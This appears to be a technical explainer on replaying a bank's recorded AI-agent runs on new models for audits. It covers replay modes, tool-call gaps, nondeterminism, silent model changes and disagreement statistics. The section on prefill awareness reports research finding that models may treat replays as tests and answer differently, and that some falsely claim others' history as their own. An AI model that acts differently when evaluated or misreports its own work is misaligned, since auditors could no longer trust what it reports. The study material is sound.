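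ActiveGraph can also *fork* a run, copying its events up to a chosen point and continuing from there with different settings. A fork at step 150 of a 200-step run executes only the steps from 150 onwards. In the demonstration, a run with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls produces the same log every time because all responses come from stored files. *The Log is the Agent* makes no claim about task performance and reports no test in which a different model takes over.

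### NovaFabric's replay modes

NovaFabric separates these uses into named modes. In the October report, Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists five:

| Mode | Runs the agent's program again? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | no | a read-only view of the recorded run |
| Semantic | no | a text-similarity score for the recorded responses, with no attempt to compare their meaning |
| Exact | no | a report on whether the run qualifies for an exact repeat, which requires a fixed software environment and a seed on every model call |
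| Mocked | yes | a new run of the program, with model responses and MCP tool results from the record |
| Intervention (experimental) | yes | a new run in which the user can substitute model calls; substituted tool calls change only the resulting record |

None of these is meant for running the importer's file on another live model. The Seyedkazemi Ardebili paper from September 2026 did describe such a mode, which it called "semantic". It ran the agent on a model that could differ from the original and used a judge model to compare the answers by meaning. In that paper, "exact" meant running the agent again with the same model weights and environment. If a supplier tells the bank that a "semantic replay" found no difference, the bank needs to know which of the two meanings of "semantic" applies.

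The October release also changes mocked mode, which now supplies the stored tool results that were missing in the September evaluation, at least for MCP tools and for Python tools that the developer has declared. By default, the mode now stops at any divergence, which may be a request without a recorded answer or a recorded answer that the replay never used. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the evaluation with these changes. Even if they work perfectly, mocked mode tests only the program around the model. Before bringing in a new model, the bank could use it to check that its agent still builds the same requests as in August.

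### When the record has no answer

The new model may make a tool call that the source model did not, such as a second policy search for the rules on new payees. The record contains no result for that call. Such gaps can be common. *CacheRL* (2026), which uses recorded tool calls to train models, reports an exact match for only 50% of lookups. The match rate for an agent with three tools and a narrow task may be higher or lower, but any whole-run replay, including the "mock replay" that Vispute and Kadam propose, needs a rule for calls with no recorded result.

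The safest rule for the live systems is to stop the run when the new model makes a call that was not recorded. Kitaru can do this, and ZenML describes it as the guarantee that no unrecorded call reaches a live system. But stopping skews the results, because the only runs that finish are those in which the new model made the same calls as the old one. Suppose the bank replays 200 alerts and 60 runs stop. In the remaining 140, the new model gives a different recommendation 7 times, or 5%. If it would also have differed in 18 of the 60 stopped runs, the true rate is 25 out of 200, or 12.5%.

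*Firefly* (2026) describes software that returns an error when it finds no similar call in its record, which keeps the run going. The new model then has to decide with what looks like a broken tool, and a cautious model may escalate for that reason alone. The type of response can matter too, because *Firefly*'s software returns a tool error where a real policy search with no hits would normally return an empty list, which a compliance officer would interpret quite differently.

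A third option is to call the real tool, if it only reads data. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle tool errors, uses recorded answers first and live tools second. For the bank, this would turn part of the frozen replay into a live rerun. If the compliance department has rewritten paragraph 4.3 since August, the second search could return the new wording while the first returns the old one. The model would then have two contradictory rules in its context, which was not the case on the day of the decision.

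Finally, the bank could use a *tool simulator*, a language model that invents plausible results for calls the record does not contain. *CRITICTOOL* uses GPT-4o for this when neither a recorded answer nor a live tool is available. The simulator in *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, receives the eight most similar recorded calls as examples. *Firefly* lets its simulator write a new response only if a call differs from a recorded one in a minor detail, such as the file format. As a result, 78.9% of the responses the agent received were exact copies of real ones.

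Audits tend to concern unusual cases, but the most plausible simulated result is usually an ordinary one. Most sanctions checks find nothing, so if the new model checks another name, the simulator will probably return "no match" and push the recommendation towards "dismiss". Simulators can also get the details of a tool wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with the real tools of Lark, a workplace app, and found that a baseline simulator produced generic error messages instead of the server's specific error codes.

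Some systems avoid most gaps by accepting looser matches. *CacheRL* looks first for an exact match, then for a call with similar wording, and if both fail, it returns any stored result from the same tool. This may be tolerable in training, where the designers adjusted the reward to allow for the noise, but in the bank's replay it could give the model another customer's profile.

Stopping the run is the easiest of these rules to defend in an audit, as long as the auditor reports how many runs stopped and doesn't treat the rest as a fair sample. The auditor should choose a rule before the first replay and apply it to every model. If the bank uses a simulator, it can follow *GroupTravelBench*, which logs simulated responses separately from real ones.

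Replaying only the last call avoids most of these problems, but the new model may still call a tool instead of giving a recommendation. The auditor can count that as a separate outcome. If the new model returns "escalate" eleven times, "dismiss" three times and a request for another policy search six times, the six search requests suggest that the importer's file did not always give the model enough information to decide.

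## How much do runs differ when nothing has been changed?

Before comparing two models on the importer's alert, the auditor needs to know how much each model's answers vary when nothing has been changed. If the source model escalates in sixteen of twenty replays, a single "dismiss" from another model is weak evidence that the models treat the file differently. The same saved state can produce different answers because the software draws tokens at random, because rounding on the provider's servers depends on how busy they are, and because providers sometimes change a model without announcing it.

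### Random draws

For every token *i* in its vocabulary, the model computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T* is the temperature. In the simplest case, the verdict is a single token, and at *T* = 1 "escalate" has a probability of 0.8 and the alternative 0.2. At *T* = 0.5, the formula squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so "escalate" rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. At *T* = 0, it reaches 100%.

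An auditor who sets the temperature to zero to remove noise would therefore count twenty escalations in twenty replays and not learn that the decision was fairly close. If the model writes out its reasons first, at temperature zero it follows only one line of reasoning, which could end in either verdict. The replays should use the same temperature the agent used in August.

A fixed seed helps reproduce a particular run, but twenty replays with the same seed are nearly identical, so they are of little use for measuring how much runs differ.

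### Rounding and server load

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it produces.

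Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences in ordinary text generation to changes in the set of requests a server processes. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions. If the server processes exactly the same set of requests, it gives exactly the same results. The lab therefore rejects, for ordinary text generation, the common explanation among engineers that results vary because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order and the additions follow that order.

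*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in its batch, the software splits it between two processing units to keep both busy, and they compute (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, both units have enough work without splitting any row, so one unit adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two sums can differ in their last digits. The importer's alert could therefore get slightly different token probabilities on a busy Monday morning than at night, even with the same text and model.

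Such differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but that can happen at many points in a long answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

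One different token can change everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on a Llama model, first one at a time and then under a normal server load. Usually, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but the texts had almost no matching stretches after it. They compared exact tokens, so a harmless paraphrase also counts as a difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can noticeably change a model's responses. Reasoning models are especially prone to this, it reports, because early rounding differences grow into different chains of thought. The model might reason for 1,900 tokens before its verdict on the importer's file, so there are many points where a near-tie between two possible tokens could change the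 rest of its reasoning.

### Software that repeats a run exactly

Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* versions of kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU. These versions add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new kernels, or 42 with an improved version of one of them.

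Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this idea. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, describes its mode as in beta. One example on the page uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed, so the mode is meant to make even random sampling repeatable.

Other researchers have looked for faster methods. In one measurement by Gond and colleagues, a server handling eleven requests produced 931 tokens per second normally, but about 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer. Their system instead generates text at full speed, recomputes short stretches of it in a fixed way, and returns to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of the requests never needed correction. Zhao and colleagues pad each batch with empty slots to keep its size constant while the model generates text, and report 15% to 324% more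 throughput than with batch-invariant kernels.

These modes are worth testing before anyone relies on them. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether each token's scores stayed bit-for-bit identical when they varied the batch and the way the server processed or reused the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups they tested in vLLM's and SGLang's repeatable modes matched every time. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading a finished text in one go and generating it token by token. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models although Gemma 2 is, all four set-ups failed some comparisons in every category. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged. Qin and colleagues also built an engine with a machine-checked proof of repeatability, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

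A bank that runs an open-weight model itself could use such a mode to let a second auditor reproduce each of the twenty replays exactly, provided the bank records each replay's own seed. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes to the hardware, software version, number format or number of GPUs that share the model, so the replays may no longer match exactly after the bank replaces its servers. A customer of a hosted model can't switch on such a mode.

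### Silent changes by the provider

The model itself may also change between two replays. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each being one model as offered by one provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and asked for a single token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They flagged a change when the log probabilities shifted much more than usual.

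The study found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which one might expect to be more stable because anyone can download the weights. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers did not reply and two said they could not share details.

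Endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes per year. At that rate, a model would have about a 9% chance of changing at least once in the six weeks after a decision. The rate varies a lot between providers, so this is only a rough guide for the bank.

A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirms one of these changes, showing that the provider had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied, because even a tiny change in the model can then change which one it picks at temperature zero. By the same logic, a borderline recommendation is more likely than a clear one to flip after a silent change, and complaints tend to be about borderline recommendations.

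Some changes are accidental and temporary. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. Twenty replays run in one afternoon during such a period might include both normal and degraded answers, or only one kind.

If the bank replayed the alert soon after the decision, the auditor can check for a change with a permutation test, which the 2025 study also used. Suppose sixteen of twenty replays in August escalated the alert, and nine of twenty did in October. The auditor pools the forty answers, splits them at random into two groups of twenty, and repeats the split many times. About 5% of the random splits produce a gap of seven or more, so a gap this large would be unusual if nothing had changed. A significant result doesn't identify the cause, which could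 be a change the provider made or a mistake in the October set-up.

### Which parts of two runs to compare

Two runs can reach the same recommendation in different ways. The *comparison level* is the part of the runs that the auditor compares. Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels, which would apply to the importer's alert as follows:

| Comparison level | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|
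| Recommendation | one run escalates and the other dismisses |
| Tools used | only one run searches the policy |
| Order of tools, including repeats | one run checks sanctions before looking up the customer |
| Arguments as well | one run checks the payee's directors and the other only the company |
| Results as well | the same sanctions check returns a partial match in one run and no match in the other |

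If two runs use tools in the same order, they must also use the same tools, but runs that use the same tools can use them in different orders. Agreement on the recommendation neither implies nor follows from agreement on the tools or their order, so two runs can use identical tools and recommend different things.

Khatchadourian's data come from 2,957 recorded runs on two synthetic tasks with 50 cases each. One is the alert task that resembles the bank's. In the other, called data operations, the agent investigates a faulty data record and decides whether to fix, escalate or quarantine it. Each of the twelve configurations paired a model with one of the tasks. Local models ran each case eight times, and hosted models ran each case three times.

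The measure is *unanimity*, the percentage of cases in which all recorded runs agree. The table leaves out Granite 3.3, which never called a tool and gave unanimous recommendations on all 50 alerts.

| Model | Runs per case | Alerts: recommendation / tools / order | Data operations: recommendation / tools / order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 94 / 94 / 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 / 100 / 92 | 84 / 80 / 74 |
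| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68 / 88 / 66 | 94 / 76 / 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68 / 59 / 41 | not included |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 / 100 / 44 | 84 / 56 / 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 / 98 / 44 | 64 / 36 / 20 |

In data operations, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in every run on 84% of cases but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. Much of the variation in order may be harmless, since the order of two independent lookups seldom matters. But in one case, a record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine" and only one also called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. Comparing only the recommendations would have missed this difference.

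For three alerts, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order in every run but still reached different decisions. The model may have passed the tools different arguments, or it may have drawn different conclusions from the same results.

These numbers come from whole runs that started from the alert, so a decision may have changed because the agent saw different evidence. The models are also old. *DFAH-Bench* found newer models fairly consistent, but it used a different measure and different cases.

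Khatchadourian describes several weaknesses in the records. When the parser found no valid decision in an answer, it filled in the last label on the list, which was "investigate" for alerts and "quarantine" for data operations. The logs don't mark these defaults, so even the three matching "quarantine" decisions on the negative price could, in principle, be parser failures. Where the decision changed between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the tool results empty, so nobody can check whether different results explain the different decisions. The logs for the Claude models list a temperature of zero, but the requests did not include a temperature.

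### Why unanimity depends on the number of runs

GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 4 both score 84% for their decisions in data operations, but GPT-OSS had to agree with itself eight times and Sonnet only three. If a model gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that *k* independent runs all agree is

0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*.

The chance that all runs give the same label is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. The model is equally variable in both cases, but the less likely label has more chances to appear in a longer series.

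If each model split every case between two labels in the same proportion, the two scores of 84% unanimity would correspond to splits of about 94 to 6 with three runs and about 98 to 2 with eight. Real cases differ in difficulty, so these splits are only illustrative, but GPT-OSS was probably the steadier of the two. To compare models fairly, the bank would have to use the same number of runs for each or choose a measure that doesn't depend on the number of runs.

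One such measure is *self-disagreement*, the chance that two runs of one model on one saved state give different recommendations. The auditor can estimate it as the share of all pairs of runs that differ. With sixteen escalations and four dismissals, 16 × 4 = 64 of the 190 pairs differ, or 34%. More runs make this estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

### Separating a difference between models from chance

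Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that model A gives label *i*, and *q*ᵢ the same for model B. Two runs of model A both give label *i* with probability *p*ᵢ², so they agree on some label with probability Σ *p*ᵢ². This gives three quantities:

- self-disagreement of A: 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²
- self-disagreement of B: 1 − Σ *q*ᵢ²
- *cross-model disagreement*, the chance that one run of each model gives different recommendations: 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ

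*Excess disagreement* is cross-model disagreement minus the average self-disagreement of the two models:

(1 − Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) − ½(1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²) − ½(1 − Σ *q*ᵢ²)
= ½ Σ *p*ᵢ² + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ² − Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ
= ½ Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

The last line is a sum of squares, so excess disagreement is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give every label with the same probability. (An estimate from a small number of runs can still come out slightly below zero.)

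Suppose model A escalates the importer's alert 80% of the time and model B 60%. A run of A and a run of B differ when one escalates and the other dismisses, which happens in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of pairs. Two runs of A differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs and two runs of B in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, an average of 40%. The excess of the first figure over this average is 4 percentage points, the same as the formula gives, ½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04.

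Models A and B disagreed 44% of the time, but two runs of model B differ even more often than that. Most of the 44% would remain even if both models had identical probabilities. If the auditor reported only that figure, the bank might think the models were in serious conflict.

On the other hand, 4% understates the difference. With two labels, excess disagreement is the square of the gap between the escalation rates, so a gap of 20 percentage points gives an excess of only 4%. If a bank had 10,000 alerts like this one, it would send 2,000 fewer to investigators with model B. The auditor should report both escalation rates alongside the excess.

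The auditor should also calculate the excess for each alert before averaging. Suppose model A always escalates one alert and dismisses another, while model B does the opposite. Both models have an overall escalation rate of 50%, even though they disagree on both alerts. Calculating the excess for each alert and then averaging gives 100%.

All these quantities depend on the settings. In the simplified case where the verdict is one token, both models would always escalate at temperature zero, and the excess would disappear.

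### How many repeats and how many cases?

For a single alert with two possible labels, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs that each model needs:

*n* ≈ 8 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two escalation rates. The factor of 8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The expression in square brackets equals the average self-disagreement, and the denominator equals the excess, so the formula becomes

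*n* ≈ 8 × average self-disagreement / excess disagreement.

For the importer's alert, this gives 8 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 80 runs of each model. With twenty runs each, the auditor would miss the difference more than two times out of three. Twenty runs are about enough if model B escalates only 40% of the time, which makes the excess 16%. If it escalates 70% of the time, the excess is 1% and each model needs about 300 runs.

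Running every alert this many times would be expensive. If the bank wants to know whether two models differ across its alerts overall, it can run each alert fewer times and average the excess. Each model needs at least two runs per alert, because the auditor can't measure self-disagreement from one. The following table assumes that every alert has the same 80–60 split, and again allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. All the numbers are approximate.

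| Runs per model on each alert | Alerts needed | Total model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 540 | 2,160 |
| 5 | 75 | 750 |
| 10 | 22 | 440 |
| 80 | 1 | 160 |

Running one alert many times looks efficient in the table only because every alert in the example shows the same difference. Suppose instead that the models behave identically on eight alerts out of nine and differ by 60 percentage points on the ninth. The average excess is still 0.6² / 9 = 4%, but an auditor who tests one randomly chosen alert has an eight-in-nine chance of finding no difference, however many times they run it. With twenty alerts, the chance of including at least one affected alert is about 90%. To estimate the share of affected alerts to within four percentage points, the auditor needs about 240 alerts.

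Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 study has some evidence on this trade-off. When they tried to detect small changes to a model, five prompts with ten samples each worked better than one prompt with fifty. Using more prompts helped because some inputs reveal a given difference between models and others don't, which is probably true for the bank too. The best ratio of prompts to samples may be different for the bank, though, because the study's prompts didn't ask for anything like a recommendation.

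The bank could sensibly run a few hundred alerts five times on each model, then rerun those that look different many more times. It should use only the new runs to confirm a difference. If it tests 200 alerts separately, each with a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't real, about ten will appear to differ even if the models are identical.

### Turning free text into labels

The bank's agent has to end its answer with "escalate" or "dismiss", so its recommendation is usually easy to parse. Many other agents write recommendations in free text, such as "I would hold this payment until the importer confirms the director's date of birth." The auditor has to turn these into labels before calculating any of the quantities above.

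It's safer to leave the original request alone and label the answers afterwards, because asking the replay model for a fixed label changes the saved state. The auditor first writes down the possible labels and a rule for unclear answers, ideally before reading any of the new models' answers. Then a person or another language model assigns the labels without knowing which model wrote which answer. A second person labels a sample independently, to show how often the labels are wrong.

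The labels should be based on what the bank would do next. "Escalate and hold the payment" and "escalate but release the payment" are both escalations, but only the first would have delayed the importer by nine days. If the complaint is about the delay, they need separate labels. Recommendations that are worded differently but lead to the same action should get the same label.

Khatchadourian makes a similar point about comparing tool calls. The order of fields in a request may not matter, but a different account number usually does, so the experimenter should decide which differences to ignore and not drop fields just to improve the agreement score. The comparison should also distinguish missing data from an empty result.

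Labelling errors can make a model look less consistent than it is and make two models look more alike. If the labeller confuses "escalate" and "dismiss" in 5% of answers at random, a model that always escalates appears to give different answers in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs. The measured gap between two models also shrinks to 90% of its true size, so an excess of 4% becomes 0.9² × 4%, or about 3.2%.

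Labelling errors that affect only one model are more dangerous, because they can make two models look different when they aren't. Suppose both models escalate 80% of the time, but model B writes more cautiously, and the labeller reads a quarter of its escalations as dismissals. Model B's apparent rate falls to 60%, and the auditor finds an excess of 4%, all due to the labeller's errors. To catch this, the second person's sample should include enough answers from each model to compare the labeller's error rates between models.

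## Does it matter that another model wrote the earlier steps?

When the auditor sends the importer's file to a new model, the source model's three tool calls appear as the new model's own earlier steps. If it had chosen its own tool calls, the new model might have searched for the rules on new payees and never seen the words "reasonable grounds".

Many models also write a sentence or two between tool calls. Suppose the source model wrote, just before its policy search, "One director may be on a sanctions list, so this probably needs an investigator." The saved state ends before the verdict, but this comment nearly reveals it. If the new model then escalates, the auditor learns how it continues from this history, but not what it would have recommended if it had worked on the alert from the start.

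The same gap arises when a developer tests an unreleased model on conversations that its deployed model began, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The test in that paper may not fully reproduce the state of the tools either.

### How much does another model's history change an answer?

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect by switching models just before the last turn of a conversation. Model A wrote every reply except the last, and model B wrote the last one. They compared B's score with its score on the same conversation when it had written all the replies itself:

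switch effect = score of B after A's replies − score of B after its own replies

They tried all 72 ordered pairs of nine models, with 200 conversations per pair from each of two benchmarks.

In CoQA, a model answers ten questions about a passage, and the last answer scores between 0 and 1 depending on how many words it shares with a reference answer. The switch effects ranged from about −0.04 to +0.04. DeepSeek V3.2 lost the most, when it followed GPT-5 nano, but GPT-5 nano's score hardly changed when it followed DeepSeek. GPT-5 nano gained the most when it followed Gemini 3 Flash, a much better model on this benchmark. Of the 72 effects, 16 were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance if switching made no difference.

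These effects are small, but they occurred even though the passage stayed in the context throughout and the last model could have checked every earlier answer against it. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes treat earlier answers as settled and stay consistent with them. In the bank's replay, the new model may likewise adopt the source model's conclusion that the alert "probably needs an investigator", despite having the full sanctions result.

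The effects were larger in Multi-IF, where a user adds checkable demands over three turns, such as a maximum length or a required keyword, and only a conversation that meets all of them counts as a success. Nano's success rate rose by 13 percentage points after Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell by almost 8 points after nano's replies, while nano gained almost 10 points from Haiku's. (Some of these changes may just reflect how well the first model handled the early demands.)

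This is partly predictable, since a formula that adds one number for the model that wrote the history and one for the model that continues it explains 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. But the numbers for the continuing models correlated only weakly between the two benchmarks, at about 0.2. The bank would therefore have to use its own alerts to measure how sensitive a model is to other models' histories.

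Khraishi and colleagues at the British bank NatWest advise companies to log which model wrote each turn and to replay past conversations through a new model before switching to it. To calculate the switch effect, a company also needs to compare these replays with runs in which the new model produces the whole history itself.

A poor history can change which of two models looks better. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes a role-playing test in which models continued the same conversations, given either a better or a worse version of the character's earlier replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro with the better version and below it with the worse one. Similarly, if the source model took clumsy notes on the importer, a replay might favour whichever model handles them best.

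### Switching models during longer tasks

The importer's alert takes four model calls, but many agents make dozens. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one partway through coding tasks. They tested two pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, on 500 real software problems, each with tests that check whether a repair works. The second model always started with the files as the first had left them, and received either the full history, a summary or no history.

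The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over seven switching points. The single models' scores vary between columns because each column includes only tasks that were still unfinished at the switch.

| | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
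| Switch with full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Switch with first model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Switch without history | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The stronger models did better without the weaker model's history, while the weaker models did better with the stronger model's history. The clearest case is Sol, which solved 67.5% of the problems with Luna's full history and 79.7% with only the files. All four differences between full history and no history are statistically significant. However, each task ran only once per configuration, so the study can't separate these differences from run-to-run variation on a single task.

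A long history can also be expensive. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full history, the average task cost $1.61, more than twice the $0.72 for using Opus from the start, mainly because every further call to Opus included Haiku's history. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90, including what was already spent on Haiku, and solved more problems. With the GPT pair, however, switching to Sol with the full history cost less than using Sol throughout, at $0.36 compared with $0.47.

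For an audit, the results on quality matter more than those on cost. An auditor may underestimate a strong model that continues from a weak model's history, or overestimate a weak model that continues from a strong model's history.

The harm to stronger models isn't universal, however. When Ganz and colleagues tried tasks in which the user revealed the requirements bit by bit, switching from Haiku to Opus with the full history recovered 86% of the gap between the two models' scores, compared with 47% in the coding tasks. Opus was the first to have all the requirements, so it made the decisive step itself. The importer's alert is similar because the policy extract arrives last, so the harm may be smaller than in coding.

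### Do models notice that they didn't write the history?

A replay model that recognises that it didn't write the earlier steps might give them less weight, or treat the replay as a test and answer more cautiously than it would in production. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models can recognise such text. The study used 14 versions of each of 198 conversations, for a total of 2,772 items per model. In 2,376 of these, text from another source replaced one of the assistant's replies. The other 396 were unaltered controls. Each model rated how likely it was that a particular reply came from a different source than the rest.

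If one picks an altered and an unaltered reply at random, Claude Opus 4.6 gives the altered one the higher rating about 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 reached 66%, and GPT-4.1 Mini only 34%, which means that it tended to find the unaltered replies more suspicious. (These figures leave out the easiest items, in which the inserted reply came from an unrelated conversation.)

When Wang and colleagues only asked the models to continue the conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its answers. So if a replay model doesn't mention tampering, the bank can't conclude that it accepted the history as its own.

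In this test, a single reply came from a different source than the others, whereas in the bank's replay of the importer's file, the source model wrote all the earlier turns, so none of them stands out. Another of the study's experiments is closer to the bank's replay. Wang and colleagues first found which of two options a model consistently prefers, such as independent or blockbuster video games. They then inserted an earlier reply in which the model appeared to choose the other option, and asked for its final answer. In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but still claimed the inserted reply as its own when asked.

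In an audit, the replay model should arguably go back to its own view, but models may do this to different degrees. Suppose one new model follows the earlier model's comment that the alert "probably needs an investigator" and another ignores it without saying so. The first model escalates more often, and the auditor concludes that it takes sanctions more seriously, although the two models might have treated the evidence the same way without the comment.

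Rewriting the comments in a neutral style probably wouldn't solve this. In these experiments, an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model recognised the text as foreign, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer. Separately, *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model's reply shifts towards the style of the model whose history it inherits, so two models that give similarly worded reasons for escalating may have picked up the wording from the source model.

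The auditor could ask the replay model afterwards whether it wrote the earlier steps, but the answer is not very reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful coding run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own, and some models were generally more willing to claim successful runs than failed ones. In another case, evaluation software had added hidden tags to the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for saying it hadn't written those messages. The bank's converter could leave similar traces, so the auditor should compare the saved and translated requests for added text as well as missing text.

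Another option is to tell the replay model that a different model wrote the earlier steps, but this may not help much. When Ganz and colleagues added such a message, the share of problems that Opus solved after taking over from Haiku rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

### Three ways to run the replay

The auditor can leave the inherited history in place, remove the source model's comments, or let the new model start from the original request. The escalation rates in the table are invented.

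| What the model receives | What its answer measures | Source model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saved state, unchanged | its decision at the end of the source model's work | 80% | 60% |
| The saved state without the source model's comments | its judgement of the evidence that the source model collected | 75% | 50% |
| The original alert and instructions | its recommendation after requesting its own evidence | 78% | 45% |

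Removing the comments lowers both rates, so in this example the comments had pushed both models towards escalating. They had also reduced the difference between the models, which grows from 20 to 25 percentage points without them. When the new model starts from the alert, its rate falls by another 5 points because it requests different evidence or writes different comments.

The auditor would need about 390 runs with the comments and 390 without to tell 60% from 50% on this alert alone, so comparing the three kinds of replay across many alerts makes more sense.

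The unchanged saved state is the right choice for the source model, because it reproduces what that model had in its context on 3 August. It also suits a bank that plans to change models while cases are still open, since the new model would then continue from the real histories of those cases.

A comparison of how different models judge the same evidence is fairer if the auditor deletes the source model's prose and keeps the tool requests and results word for word. Some traces of the source model remain, such as the wording of its policy query. If the agent replaced old tool results with a summary during the run, keeping the summary also keeps the source model's interpretation, but restoring the full results gives the new model details that the source model no longer had.

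Deleting comments can also remove something useful. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. In tasks with a clear right or wrong outcome, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Scores rose in tasks that required function calls and fell in programming tasks. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. The models were also continuing their own conversations, so deleting another model's comments could have a different effect.

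The auditor should remove the comments for the source model too, because a model's own earlier replies can make its later answers less accurate. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models maths problems one piece at a time. GPT-4o mini solved 69% of them when its earlier replies stayed in the context and 90% when it received only the user's messages. Mistral 7B's score rose from 6% to 35% when its replies were removed. For Llama 4 Scout, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

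Replacing the file with a summary written by a language model may suit some models better than others. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models the same recorded GPT-5 histories, either as a structured summary or as an excerpt of the most recent turns. The structured summary improved at least one model's results on 536 of 739 tasks, but it helped all six on only 48.

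To find out what the new model would have recommended on 3 August, the auditor has to start it from the original alert. Even then, a frozen replay can give the new model only the results that the source model requested, because the record contains no others.

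## How well do replays predict what a new model does in use?

A bank that plans to change models cares mostly about how the new model will handle future alerts. Suppose the new model escalates 30% of last month's alerts in a replay. That figure is a useful forecast only if the model also escalates about 30% of next month's alerts, and the bank can't check that until it has switched.

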